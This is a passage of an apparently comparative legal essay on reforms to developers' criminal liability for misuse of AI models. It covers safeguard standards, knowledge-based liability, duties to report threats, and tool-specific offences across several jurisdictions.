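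Legislators could also protect developers who meet a published standard for safeguards. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues see two possible changes, an explicit duty to prevent abuse images or lighter requirements for low-risk uses. A fixed standard would give Developer A the certainty it lacks in England. But filters that meet it in 2026 may be useless in 2028, and large firms can document compliance more easily than hobbyists. Compliance also should not excuse an employee who knows about a particular crime.

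The most important change for the United States would be to treat specific and nearly certain knowledge of a grave crime as enough for liability, as Justice Sotomayor suggested in the *Cox Communications* case and Judge Parker argued in 1940. B's reviewer could then no longer rely on her indifference to avoid liability. Companies might respond by reading fewer conversations, so the change would need something like the EU's protection for hosts that look for illegal content in good faith.

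A duty to report credible threats to life would avoid making the reviewer an accessory to murder, but it would also lead to innocent users being reported to the police. If B reported all 500 accounts that its reviewers flagged in the earlier example, the police would receive the names of 460 harmless people, including some who had been writing novels and some who had confided in a machine because they trusted nobody else.

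Germany and Japan could adopt an offence limited to tools designed for crime, like the one in the English Fraud Act, without changing their rules on accessories. The offence would not cover a developer who supplies a general model to many people and is indifferent to whether some of them use it for crime, because such a model is not designed for crime even if 40 per cent of its users are criminals.

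Japan's threshold covers that case, and other legislatures could copy it. But the share of users who commit crimes is hard to prove, especially for an open-weight model. A legislature could partly avoid this problem by requiring proof that the developer had actually learned of widespread crime and then released a new version without trying to reduce it. That rule would not punish A in the original case. It would punish A in the table's second row, but not a developer who deliberately avoided learning of the crime.
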